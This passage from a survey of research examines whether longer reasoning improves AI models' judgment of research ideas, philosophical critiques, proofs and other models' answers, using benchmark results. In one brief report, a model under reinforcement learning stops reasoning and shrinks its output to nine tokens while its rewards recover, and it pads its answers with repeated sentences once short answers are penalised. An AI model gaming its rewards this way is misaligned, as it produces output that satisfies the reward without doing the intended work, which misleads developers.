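Mule and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on their pairs. One version learned to give only the answer. The others learned to reason first, through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions. Before the reinforcement learning, most of these imitated written reasoning, such as explanations taken from papers comparing the two methods.

| Training | What the model writes before its answer | Main test | Other fields | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
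|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Nothing | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Examples from papers, then DAPO | Coherent reasoning | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| Examples from papers, then Dr. GRPO | Short, often superficial reasons | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| DAPO without examples | Almost nothing by the end of training | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO are two variants of the same reinforcement learning method. On the main test, the model that answers directly beats every model trained to reason, and it beats GPT-5 at high effort by 16 points. On the other fields, it no longer leads GPT-5, and the other three models in the table do slightly better than it. Mule and colleagues take this as a sign that the reasoning models learned something more robust.

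The models' outputs make that hard to accept. The model trained with DAPO alone stopped reasoning during training. Its output shrank to nine tokens, but its rewards recovered. When Mule and colleagues penalised short answers, it repeated three or four sentences before answering. The model trained with Dr. GRPO gave shorter and shorter reasons but scored best on both outside tests. In one case it called an idea "more recent" when neither description had a date. The model that kept reasoning coherently beat the model that answered directly by 2.7 points on the other fields and lost to it on the remaining two tests.

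Imitating a stronger model's reasoning did not work well either. Mule and colleagues collected GPT-5's reasoning at high effort, kept only the 1,369 cases where its prediction was correct, and trained Qwen3 on them. Qwen3's accuracy on the main test was then 25.5%, about the level of random guessing. Reinforcement learning raised this to 68.9%, the lowest final score among the trained Qwen3 models that went through it.

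### Forks in long tasks

Research also involves many smaller decisions, such as whether to keep repairing a failing method or try another. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 502 such decisions by AI agents to build Taste-Bench, which they present in *The Tasteful Agent* and which is unrelated to TastyBench. Of these decisions, 390 come from software engineering and 112 from AI research tasks.

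Some of these decisions came from two attempts at the same task that went in different directions, where one succeeded and the other failed. Others came from a single agent that took one direction, ran into an error, and then finished the task another way. The model under test sees the task, the work up to the decision and the two options, but nothing that happened afterwards. In one question, an agent has to repair a language model whose table of word representations has been corrupted. The agent can retrain the table or look for a number to multiply the whole table by. Retraining reduced the model's loss, a measure of error, to 7.38, while the best multiplier left it at 10.15.

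As in the leaderboard study, a model has to choose correctly in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with an average of 59.7% over the two domains, though it also wrote the questions. Pan and colleagues then ran two models at three effort settings, keeping the questions and prompts the same:

| Model | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
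| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% (low) | 55.6% (xhigh) | 56.0% (max) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.4% (no reasoning) | 45.8% (high) | 45.6% (max) |

The 95% confidence interval for the change from lowest to highest effort runs from −3.2 to +2.8 points for Sol and from −1.6 to +6.0 for Luna. This rules out a large overall gain for Sol, but Luna could have gained a few points. The comparison is one of the cleanest available because the agents could not gather more evidence at higher effort, unlike GPT-5.5 in FutureSim.

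The one exception was Luna's accuracy on the research questions alone, which rose from 43.8% without reasoning to 54.5% at the highest reasoning setting. The gain was 12 questions out of 112, and Sol showed no such gain, so it could be chance. But these questions are the closest to research judgment, so a larger set would be worth testing.

Pan and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning fails because the evidence that decides the question appears only later. They had GPT-5.5 read each question with its correct answer and judge how far ahead one would have to see to answer it. Averaged over 14 models, accuracy was 62.3% on questions where a decisive fact was already visible and 21.0% on questions where only a test or further work could settle the choice. Sol and Luna also reasoned longest on the questions that needed further work.

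This explains the results on the hardest questions well, but not on the easier ones. When a decisive fact was already visible, Sol's accuracy was 79.1% at low effort and 79.7% at the highest setting. If Sol had only needed more computation on these questions, more reasoning should have helped. Perhaps some of the facts looked decisive only because GPT-5.5 already had the answer.

A model can learn from hindsight to make better choices. Pan and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B the correct answers to the engineering questions and had it write out its reasoning. They then trained a copy to reproduce this reasoning without seeing the answers. On tasks it had not been trained on, the copy scored 47.9%, compared with 30.0% for the original model. The teacher's advantage in this distillation was knowing the outcome, not thinking for longer.

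### Learning from citations

Far more research has citation counts than leaderboard scores. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) paired papers from the same subfield and period and labelled the one with more citations as better. The papers in a training pair had to differ by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of the higher count. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics. They trained several models, called Scientific Judge, on these pairs to read both papers' titles and abstracts, reason, and predict which paper had more citations.

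On 1,000 test pairs with larger differences, again shown in both orders, training raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. The trained model also scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which came out after the papers it was trained on. It improved only from 65.0% to 70.6% on biology preprints, which its training did not include.

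Tong and colleagues do not compare reasoning efforts. All versions of Scientific Judge reason before they answer, so the results show what training on citations can do but not how much the reasoning contributed.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, ask models to score 300 papers from six disciplines on a scale from 0 to 100. They ran each model at a single setting, so they also provide no comparison by reasoning effort. Their test is not a forecast, because the papers date from 1996 to 2023 and the models could look up the papers' citation counts in some of the runs.

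The correct score is a weighted average of seven measures. Citations count for 29.5%, the prestige of the journal for 15.3%, and a team score, based on the number of authors and countries, for 10.1%. The range of the references and three measures of novelty make up the rest. One physics paper on cooling trapped atoms has a total of 46.4 and a team score of 13.8. If a large international team with a team score of 100 had published the same text, the total would have been almost nine points higher. On the three measures of novelty, which come closest to the ordinary meaning of taste, the models' scores had almost no correlation with the correct ones, with or without tools.

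### What the labels measure

A benchmark score shows which of two ideas worked better for a fixed goal, but not whether the goal was worth pursuing, and judging that is a large part of research taste. Leaderboards also contain only ideas that somebody tried and published, whereas a researcher sorting through new proposals has to reject many that would never have been published.

A model could also do well by recognising which method sounds more modern, because the newer idea won in 72% of the main-test pairs from different years. Mule and colleagues' direct model was right on 84.9% of the pairs where the newer idea won and 69.7% of those where the older one did. It was also right on 65.4% of pairs from the same year, so it must have learned more than how to tell which idea is newer.

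With test results, luck is the main problem. Pan and colleagues define the better option as the one with the higher expected outcome, but they usually have only one run of each. Suppose the better direction succeeds 60% of the time and the worse one 40%. Among pairs of runs where exactly one succeeds, the better direction is the successful one in

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.6}{0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4} \approx 69\%$$

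of cases. Even a perfect judge would then score only 69%. Pan and colleagues try to remove such cases by requiring evidence that the decision caused the result. Two human reviewers agreed with the label in 170 of the 172 cases where they had a clear preference, but they had already seen the outcomes.

Citations reflect a topic's popularity and an author's fame as well as an idea's quality. To control for fame, Tong and colleagues tested pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist, and training still improved the two Qwen3 models by at least eight points. But they define a paper's impact as the citations it can expect over its whole future, and they labelled the 2025 papers by their citation counts in July 2026, so a paper that is slow to attract citations would have the wrong label.

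The main argument for using citations as labels is that no other signal is available in such quantities. Tong and colleagues argue that human ratings cost too much to collect at scale and that open-ended research has no correct answers to check against, whereas citations accumulate without anyone being paid to annotate papers. They also show that citations agree with review scores. Their 30-billion-parameter judge, trained only on citations, picked the paper with the higher review score in 88.5% of pairs submitted to a machine-learning conference. The pairs were easy, since they came from the top and bottom tenth of submissions. The result also weakens the claim that only citations are available at scale, because conferences produce thousands of expert reviews every year.

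The defence would fail if choosing ideas by these labels led to worse research than choosing them in some other way. One could test this by having a citation-trained judge and a panel of experts choose from the same list of proposals, carrying out all the proposals, and comparing the results. Tong and colleagues did not carry out any of the ideas their system proposed.

Pan and colleagues came closest to such a test. They gave an agent advice on 41 software tasks, naming the option to take and the option to avoid at each decision. The agent completed 14.6% of the tasks without advice, 39.0% with advice that followed the labels, and 33.7% with advice from the model trained on hindsight. The labels are therefore useful, at least for software engineering. But the agent also learned from the advice which decisions it would face, and Pan and colleagues did not test advice from the untrained model,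 so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from better judgment.

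## Judging arguments against expert ratings

No future event will settle whether utilitarianism is correct, so researchers who test a model's judgment on philosophical questions can compare its verdicts with those of people who know the subject.

Researchers first had models criticise texts whose faults are easier to confirm. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues had models critique summaries, which a reader can check against the original text. In 2024 OpenAI's CriticGPT looked for bugs in code. Cooper and colleagues' LMCA dataset covers subjects where faults are harder to confirm, such as ethics, decision theory, AI safety and politics, and tests whether a model can tell a good critique from a bad one.

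### How the experts rate a critique

Each item in LMCA pairs a position, such as a short argument or a blog post, with a critique meant to refute it. The September 2025 version has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, and language models wrote 478 of the critiques. To find hard cases, Cooper and colleagues had their best judge models rate many model-written critiques and selected from those the judges disagreed on. They also added some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly.

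The experts give each critique seven ratings between 0 and 1:

| Dimension | What a rating of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Every statement in the critique is true |
| Clarity | A careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
| Dead weight | Nothing in the critique contributes to an argument |
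| Single issue | The critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | The critique refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality |

A critique's centrality multiplied by its strength is the fraction by which it should reduce the confidence of people who found the position convincing. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z follows from either, which gives Z a 75% chance. Someone who learns that X is false should lower their estimate for Z from 75% to 50%. This is a drop of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only half refutes X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6.

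The overall rating starts from this product. Insight and good writing might raise it from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation in a confused and error-ridden text might get only 0.5. Against a position that defends dualism, the reply that most philosophers reject dualism is true but has a strength of 0, because only arguments about the issue itself count.

An expert takes 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. The experts don't see who wrote it, though the style often makes this obvious. When two experts give very different ratings, they discuss them, and an expert who has overlooked something can add a new rating. The dataset also keeps the original rating.

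These discussions also tested the premise behind LMCA, that people can agree about arguments more easily than about conclusions. Four experts rated the same 52 critiques, two others rated some of them, and the group then met for seven to eight hours to discuss their differences. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. The experts largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. Their hardest disputes were more often about what a text meant than about philosophy. For instance, they could not always tell whether a critique raised a new problem or one the position already accounted for. These results support the premise, though six people who discuss a rubric for hours may come to share its assumptions.

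### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers consider impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Whatever Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. Premise 1 is only about what Aunt Dahlia thinks, so someone who believes that nobody has any moral obligations could accept it. The moral content comes from premise 2, because anyone who accepts that all her beliefs are true must also accept her beliefs about what people ought to do. Another critique makes this point, and the same experts gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

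Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9. It noted that premise 1 describes a belief, which defeats the critique. It then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through what Aunt Dahlia believes, and praised the critique under one heading of the rubric after another. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. The model used most of its several-hundred-word analysis to fill in the rubric, and never considered whether a person could accept premise 1 and still deny that Bertie ought to do anything.

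A longer chain of thought might well have included that question. It takes one sentence to ask, and it is easy to see that the answer is decisive. If longer reasoning helps on any open questions, it should help on items like this one.

### Measuring errors of ranking

A model can agree with the experts about which critiques are better and still use the scale differently, for example by giving everything a high rating. Cooper and colleagues therefore use a measure that depends only on how the model ranks critiques of the same position. For each pair of critiques, the loss is zero if the model and the expert prefer the same one, the gap between the expert's two ratings if they prefer different ones, and half that gap if the model rates both equally. The weighted pairwise ranking error averages this loss over all pairs for each position, then over positions.

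Suppose an expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a model rates them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2:

| Expert's ratings | Model's ratings | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 |

The error for this position is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17. If the model had instead confused the two weaker critiques, the error would have been 0.3 / 3 = 0.10. The weighting makes sense because a small gap, such as 0.45 against 0.43, may just be noise in the expert's ratings.

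On the whole dataset, random ratings had an error of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model in September 2025, had an error of 0.080. The measure misses some serious mistakes. For example, Opus 4 rated the worthless critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument 0.9, but that rating would add no error in the comparison with the good critique if Opus 4 rated the good one 0.95.

### Ten pairs with and without thinking

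Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without built-in "thinking". For the first six pairs in the table, they switched thinking on or off in the same model. Each of the other four pairs consists of two related models, only one of which the developer had trained to think.

| Model | Error without thinking | Error with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
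| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-30B (Instruct, Thinking) | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-4B (Instruct, Thinking) | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| Mistral Medium, Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| Mistral Small, Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Thinking lowered the error in six of the ten pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. The average error fell from 0.125 to 0.123. Across the six pairs that used the same model, the average change was zero to three decimal places.

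Choosing a better model made much more difference than thinking did. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, had an error of 0.148, compared with 0.090 for Opus 4.1 without thinking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has no thinking mode, had a lower error (0.103) than the reasoning models o1 (0.122) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.115), but these differences are within the margins of error.

The test could have missed a modest benefit. Each error in the table has a 95% margin of roughly 0.02, so thinking could have reduced Opus 4.1's error by a fifth without a clear difference in the figures. Both members of each pair rated the same critiques, so analyzing the differences directly would probably have given narrower margins, but Cooper and colleagues don't report such an analysis. Still, the average change across the ten pairs was near zero, which makes a large general benefit unlikely, at least for these models.

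The prompt told every model to think step by step before giving its rating, so even the models "without thinking" wrote out an analysis, much as Opus 4 did for Aunt Dahlia. The experiment therefore compares long reasoning with short reasoning. It doesn't show how a model would rate arguments if it had to answer immediately.

Cooper and colleagues find the result somewhat surprising, because they believe longer reasoning can improve the ratings. Their best guess is that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, where they can check the answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. They found that giving a model a few worked examples could make it reason more thoroughly and avoid some of its mistakes. But the examples also show the model how the experts use the scale, so the improvement may not come from the extra reasoning.

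Another possible explanation is that the model notices most of what it can in a short analysis. On the Aunt Dahlia item, Opus 4 had the decisive fact but misjudged its importance. A model with that weakness could write a much longer analysis and still defend the same rating. Under this explanation, the model needs better judgment, rather than the better training that would fix a poor habit of reasoning.

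### Ratings given at once

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* supplies the missing comparison with no reasoning at all. The experimenters asked Qwen 3.6-27B for a single digit from 0 to 9 and read off the probability $p_k$ that the model gave to each digit $k$. The immediate rating is the expected value

$$\hat r = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,p_k$$

If the model puts 50% on 7, 30% on 8 and 20% on 3, its rating is the weighted average, 6.5. Anthropic does not release these probabilities for Claude Opus 4.8, so the researchers turned off its extended thinking, asked it for a number from 0 to 99 and averaged eight answers. In both cases, they compared the immediate ratings with the average of three ratings given after a chain of thought.

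| Model | Error of immediate ratings | Error after a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.065 | 0.050 |

Reasoning reduced the ranking error by about 8% for Qwen and 23% for Opus. This is the best evidence so far that some deliberation improves a strong model's judgment of arguments, but it is weak because *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes the comparison as small and reports neither the number of critiques nor a margin of error.

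The unequal sampling makes the result harder to interpret. Qwen's immediate rating has no sampling noise, and Opus had eight immediate answers against three reasoned ones, so in this respect the comparison favours the immediate ratings. But three chains of thought may approach a critique in different ways, while eight immediate answers are probably nearly identical, so some of the gain could come from averaging different views, which a single chain would not provide. Comparing one reasoned rating with one immediate rating on the same critiques would have given a clearer result.

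If the gain is real, it and the ten pairs of 2025 fit a pattern in which some reasoning is better than none, but a long analysis adds little to a short one. Goel and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied GPT-5.5's effort in forecasting, although the model could also search for more news. Neither LMCA experiment compared no reasoning, a short analysis and long thinking in the same model, so the pattern depends on comparing different models from different years.

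Results on the same question from older argument datasets are mixed. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) converted 33 datasets into 46 tasks and tested eleven models with and without an instruction to think step by step. Nine of the tasks concern argument quality, such as which of two arguments is better or whether a claim needs revision. The paper scores these with F1, which combines the share of a category's cases that a model finds with how often the model is right when it names that category. A perfect score is 1.

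Step-by-step reasoning improved nine of the eleven models' judgments of argument quality, and the average gain across all eleven was about 0.025. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 0.394 to 0.430. The two exceptions were Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1, the strongest model tested, whose score fell from 0.440 to 0.436. Giving GPT-4.1 four examples with their correct labels raised its score to 0.477.

Step-by-step reasoning often lowered scores on another group of tasks, which includes naming the fallacy in an argument and finding its unstated premise. GPT-4.1 fell from 0.556 to 0.465 and Qwen3-32B from 0.484 to 0.358. Part of the decline has little to do with judgment, since Ajjour and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B failed to finish its reasoning in 78% of these cases. They also mention trouble with emotional language and with following the instructions.

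The quality scores are a weaker test than LMCA. Cooper and colleagues point out that the arguments in several older collections are only one or two sentences long and were rated by crowd workers. Two of the ranking tasks in ArgBench come from those collections. A model may discover little by reasoning about such a short text, and the rating may reflect a quick impression that the model can match without long reasoning.

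### What a few hundred expert ratings can teach

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* uses immediate ratings because they take little compute and are easy to train on. LMCA contains expert ratings but few explanations, and writing example reasoning for each critique would take an expert much longer than rating it. The paper therefore trains Qwen to put most of its probability on digits near the expert's rating. Training only on the average of its predicted ratings would let Qwen match a middling expert rating by splitting its probability between the two ends of the scale, without judging the critique to be middling.

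The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and the trained model beat the original on every test set. It closed about half of the gap to Opus 4.8, which rated each critique three times with full reasoning. On one test set, three passes through the 343 training critiques reduced the error from 0.111 to 0.076, and twelve passes through only 262 critiques reduced it to 0.053. The latter drop of 0.057 is nearly seven times what Qwen gained from a chain of thought in the small comparison, although the two results may come from different test critiques.

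This result supports only half of the loop borrowed from Go. The network learned to give much better answers immediately, but it learned them from a human expert. Nobody has shown on LMCA that the model's own slow reasoning could have replaced the expert, and because that reasoning brought a gain of only 8%, training on it would have improved the network little.

Most of the improvement came from learning to reject bad critiques. One test set included 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The original model gave them an average of 0.72, and it gave 29% of them at least 0.9. It gave 10% of equally bad human-written critiques a score that high. After training, it gave none in either group at least 0.9. A fluent, confident style may have misled the original model. Some of the difference between model-written and human-written critiques may also exist because Cooper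 and colleagues deliberately included model-written ones that judge models overrate.

The trained model may have learned to recognise who wrote a critique. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques in LMCA are mostly weak and that the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a judge could do well without following the argument. To test this, the experimenters had the critiques reworded, and the trained model kept its advantage. On Mandarin translations, it did worse than the original model in two of the five tests. The experimenters suspect that they stopped training too early. They tried longer training on only one of the five divisions of the data, where the trained model already beat the original in Mandarin, and it reduced the error there from 0.084 to 0.055. The model had therefore learned more than particular wordings, but a cue that survives rewording,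 such as how many specific steps a critique contains, could still account for part of the gain.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026 LMCA had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. It makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues use to compare the leading models. Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, and the other 20% from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Random guessing scores 0.

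On 10 August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of 2.1. The realistic maximum is about 91 out of 100, because the human ratings contain noise. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible judge would score about 85 on LMCA, which has 60% of the weight, and that 100 is attainable on the other two tests (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91). Scores on DTBench, one of those two tests, can barely rise further, since Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly.

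The index and the experiments on thinking use different measures. The LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The score covers critiques of different positions together, so it cannot be converted into a ranking error.

Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, about when reasoning models appeared. The index can't show how much of the rise is due to thinking, because every model ran at maximum effort and each new one also differs from the last in size and training. The experimenters could learn a good deal by rerunning Opus 5 at its lowest effort setting.

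### Relying on one main rater

Emery Cooper, the LMCA paper's lead author, rated 946 of its 951 critiques, and the ten pairs of models were scored against her ratings alone. "Correct" in that experiment therefore means close to one expert's ratings. Whether her ratings are a good enough standard depends on how much other experts agree with her.

To measure this, Cooper and colleagues used the average distance between two sets of ratings, with half the weight usually on the overall rating and the rest on the other dimensions. They compared three colleagues with GPT-5:

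| Second rater | Critiques in common | Second rater's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three gave ratings closer to Cooper's than the best model of the time did, so her ratings are not merely personal taste. But the three work with her at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and share an interest in the same debates, so their agreement is weaker evidence of how a Kantian ethicist or a political theorist would rate the same critiques.

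Some of the remaining disputes depend on intuition. One position is that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. A critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and suggests that the two are equally unfree to walk. Cooper rated the critique 0.35, and the other three rated it between 0.70 and 0.78. A model that agreed with the majority would have been further from the reference rating than one that agreed with Cooper.

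Random errors in Cooper's ratings are a minor problem for comparing long and short reasoning, because they affect both conditions alike and mainly make a real difference harder to see. A more serious problem is that longer reasoning could lead a model to a good point that Cooper missed, and the model would then lose marks for being right. She reduced this risk by rechecking the cases where she disagreed most with the strongest judge models. The risk grows as models approach the experts' level, and the index suggests that they are getting closer.

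Cooper's rechecking also provides a rare measurement of how a second look changes a human's judgment on such questions. She rechecked nearly all of her ratings for the 52 shared critiques before she saw anyone else's. Their average distance from the group's final verdict fell by more than a third, from 0.123 to 0.077. This probably overstates the benefit of rechecking, since the group's average includes her own final ratings and she had made many of the first ones under an earlier version of the rubric. She could also consult the best judge models' ratings while she rechecked, but felt that these had helped much less than going over the arguments again.

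## Language models as judges of other models' answers

Expert ratings like those in LMCA are slow to collect, so most tests of judge models use labels that are quicker to collect. The judge reads a request and two answers, then either picks the better answer or scores each one. Developers use these verdicts to compare and train models, so they would gain a lot if longer reasoning made the verdicts more accurate.

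### Preferred answers and correct answers

A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the answer labelled as better. Some labels record which answer people said they preferred, so accuracy on those pairs measures how well the judge predicts people's taste. Other labels come from an answer key, when one answer is right and the other wrong. Accuracy on these pairs measures how well the judge spots mistakes, which it can often do by solving the problem itself.

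Predicting which answer people will prefer and picking the correct answer are different abilities, and a benchmark called PPE tests them separately. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores of nine public models on it. GPT-4o was the best of the nine at predicting human preferences (67.1%) but eighth at picking correct answers (57.6%). InternLM2-20B-Reward was the best at picking correct answers (63.0%) and sixth at predicting preferences.

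Many other benchmarks combine the two kinds of label. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The Reasoning category consists of mathematics and code. If longer reasoning raised a judge's accuracy by 20 points in that category and left it unchanged in the other three, the judge's average over the four would rise by 5 points. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that longer reasoning improves judgment in general.

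### Thinking on and off in small judges

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports results by category for three small Qwen 3 models tested on RewardBench with thinking off and on. The models saw each pair of answers in both orders. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Thinking | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | Off | 64.0% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
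| Qwen 3 0.6B | On | 83.0% | 46.6% | 48.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | Off | 86.5% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | On | 93.0% | 60.1% | 71.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Off | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B | On | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Jayarao and colleagues report that thinking raised the largest model's average by 10.5 points, with nearly all of the gain coming from Reasoning (19.0 points) and Chat Hard (18.7). They write that Chat Hard consistently shows the largest gain, but in their table Reasoning gained more at every model size.

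The gain on Chat Hard is the best sign of improved judgment, because its pairs include subtle differences and trade-offs between correctness and style. But many of these pairs may have a fairly clear answer. When Jayarao and colleagues left thinking off and showed the 4B model a good answer by Claude Sonnet 3.5, its accuracy on Chat Hard rose from 60.1% to 70.3%. So in many cases, the model could identify the worse candidate by comparing both with a good answer.

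On Safety, written criteria helped the two larger models much more than thinking did. A rubric describing what a proper refusal looks like raised the 4B model's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while thinking raised it to 87.7%. The labels follow a policy about which requests a model should refuse, and a model can't work out its details by reasoning for longer. The smallest model did slightly worse with the rubric, perhaps because it could not apply the criteria.

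Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran a similar comparison with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench and two other benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. It helped little with questions of safety and knowledge, and sometimes made those verdicts worse. Zhang and colleagues read individual cases and found three patterns:

- Reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, such as the intermediate steps of a solution.
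- It was redundant when the better answer was obvious at a glance, and both modes usually agreed.
- It did harm when the judge widened the scope of the evaluation and brought in irrelevant considerations.

The harmful cases resemble the grade predictions in which Claude Opus 4 gave too much weight to sleep and stress when it reasoned longer.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a router, a program that decides for each pair whether to turn reasoning on. It is trained to get as many verdicts right as possible while keeping average compute within a fixed limit. Training gives extra weight to the pairs on which the router does worst, so that it will still work if users later ask different kinds of questions. But the router learns from labelled pairs, so a developer would have to hope that its choices also work for open questions without labels.

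### Grading proofs

Finding the best amount of reasoning requires comparing different amounts, not just turning reasoning on and off. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) ran two judges at different effort settings. Each judge reads an olympiad problem, a correct solution and a candidate proof, then gives the proof 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. A score of 6 or 7 is a pass, and agreement is the share of proofs on which the judge and a human grader make the same pass-or-fail decision.

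Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof at its default setting and 10,400 at its high setting. Its agreement with the human graders was 0.840 at both. The high setting changed ten of its 200 decisions, five to match the graders and five to differ from them, and raised the cost from $7.07 to $28.61. GPT-OSS-120B, a cheaper model with open weights, improved its agreement from 0.72 at minimal effort to 0.84 at its highest setting, on a different sample of 200 proofs.

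Most proofs in these samples fail, so a judge can reach high agreement without reading them. Grayzel's figures for the rest of the benchmark imply that failing every proof in GPT-OSS's sample would have scored about 0.685. At minimal effort, then, GPT-OSS was barely better than a judge that rejects everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - e}{1 - e}$$

Here $a$ is the observed agreement and $e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the human each pass a proof. A judge that fails every proof has a kappa of 0. Gemini's kappa was 0.655 at the default setting and 0.645 at the high setting, so correcting for chance agreement reveals no benefit from the extra reasoning.

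Gemini may have levelled off because some of the remaining disagreements are about grading standards. Grayzel had GPT-5.5, at very high effort, regrade 40 proofs on which a panel of three cheaper judges disagreed with the human grader. It agreed with the human on 22 and with the panel on 18. Its explanations typically depended on one technical decision, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it, which more thought about the proof itself won't settle. Grayzel did not examine Gemini's disagreements in this way, so it is a guess that they have the same cause.

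Running a judge several times helped only when a proof had to pass every run. GPT-OSS averaged 0.851 over four runs, and a majority vote of three runs scored 0.847. Requiring all three runs to pass a proof raised the score to 0.888, because most of GPT-OSS's errors came from passing bad proofs. A user needs human grades to find out that a judge is too lenient.

### Ten tokens or eight thousand

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (*SLMJURY*, 2026) had small models mark other models' answers to exam-style questions as correct or incorrect. The judges were also shown the correct answer. Thirteen of them gave one set of verdicts within 10 tokens and another after reasoning, with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

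Eight of the thirteen models did better on mathematics with the quick verdict, with differences of 2–7% on individual datasets. On general questions, eight did better with reasoning. The largest gain was on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out who or what a pronoun refers to. Qwen3-4B's accuracy there rose from 71.4% to 94.6%.

Reasoning hurt in mathematics, which is surprising because it usually helps most there. However, these judges already had the answers and did not have to solve the problems. The quick prompt also directed them to look only at the final answer, while the longer one called for step-by-step reasoning. A judge that finds a faulty step may reject a solution with the right final answer, and the scoring program would count this as a mistake because it checks only the final answer. The losses may therefore reflect a stricter standard of correctness more than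 poor reasoning.

The WinoGrande gain is also hard to attribute to better understanding of pronouns, because the judges were given the correct answer there too. Reasoning may only have helped Qwen3-4B work out which option the other model had chosen.

Judging correctness and judging quality seem to require different skills. Phi-4 marked answers most accurately, but it ranked ninth when Laddha and colleagues asked the judges to score conversations for overall quality. Phi-4-Reasoning, a related model trained to reason at length, ranked first. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the reference scores, compared with 0.21 for Phi-4. Two much larger language models produced the reference scores, so these correlations measure agreement with those models, not with people.

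### Whether a task is still possible

In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the judge reviews the steps taken by an AI agent that operates a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse. Each task has about nine subgoals, such as opening a file or exporting a chart. For every step, the judge decides which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. Human annotators answered the same questions.

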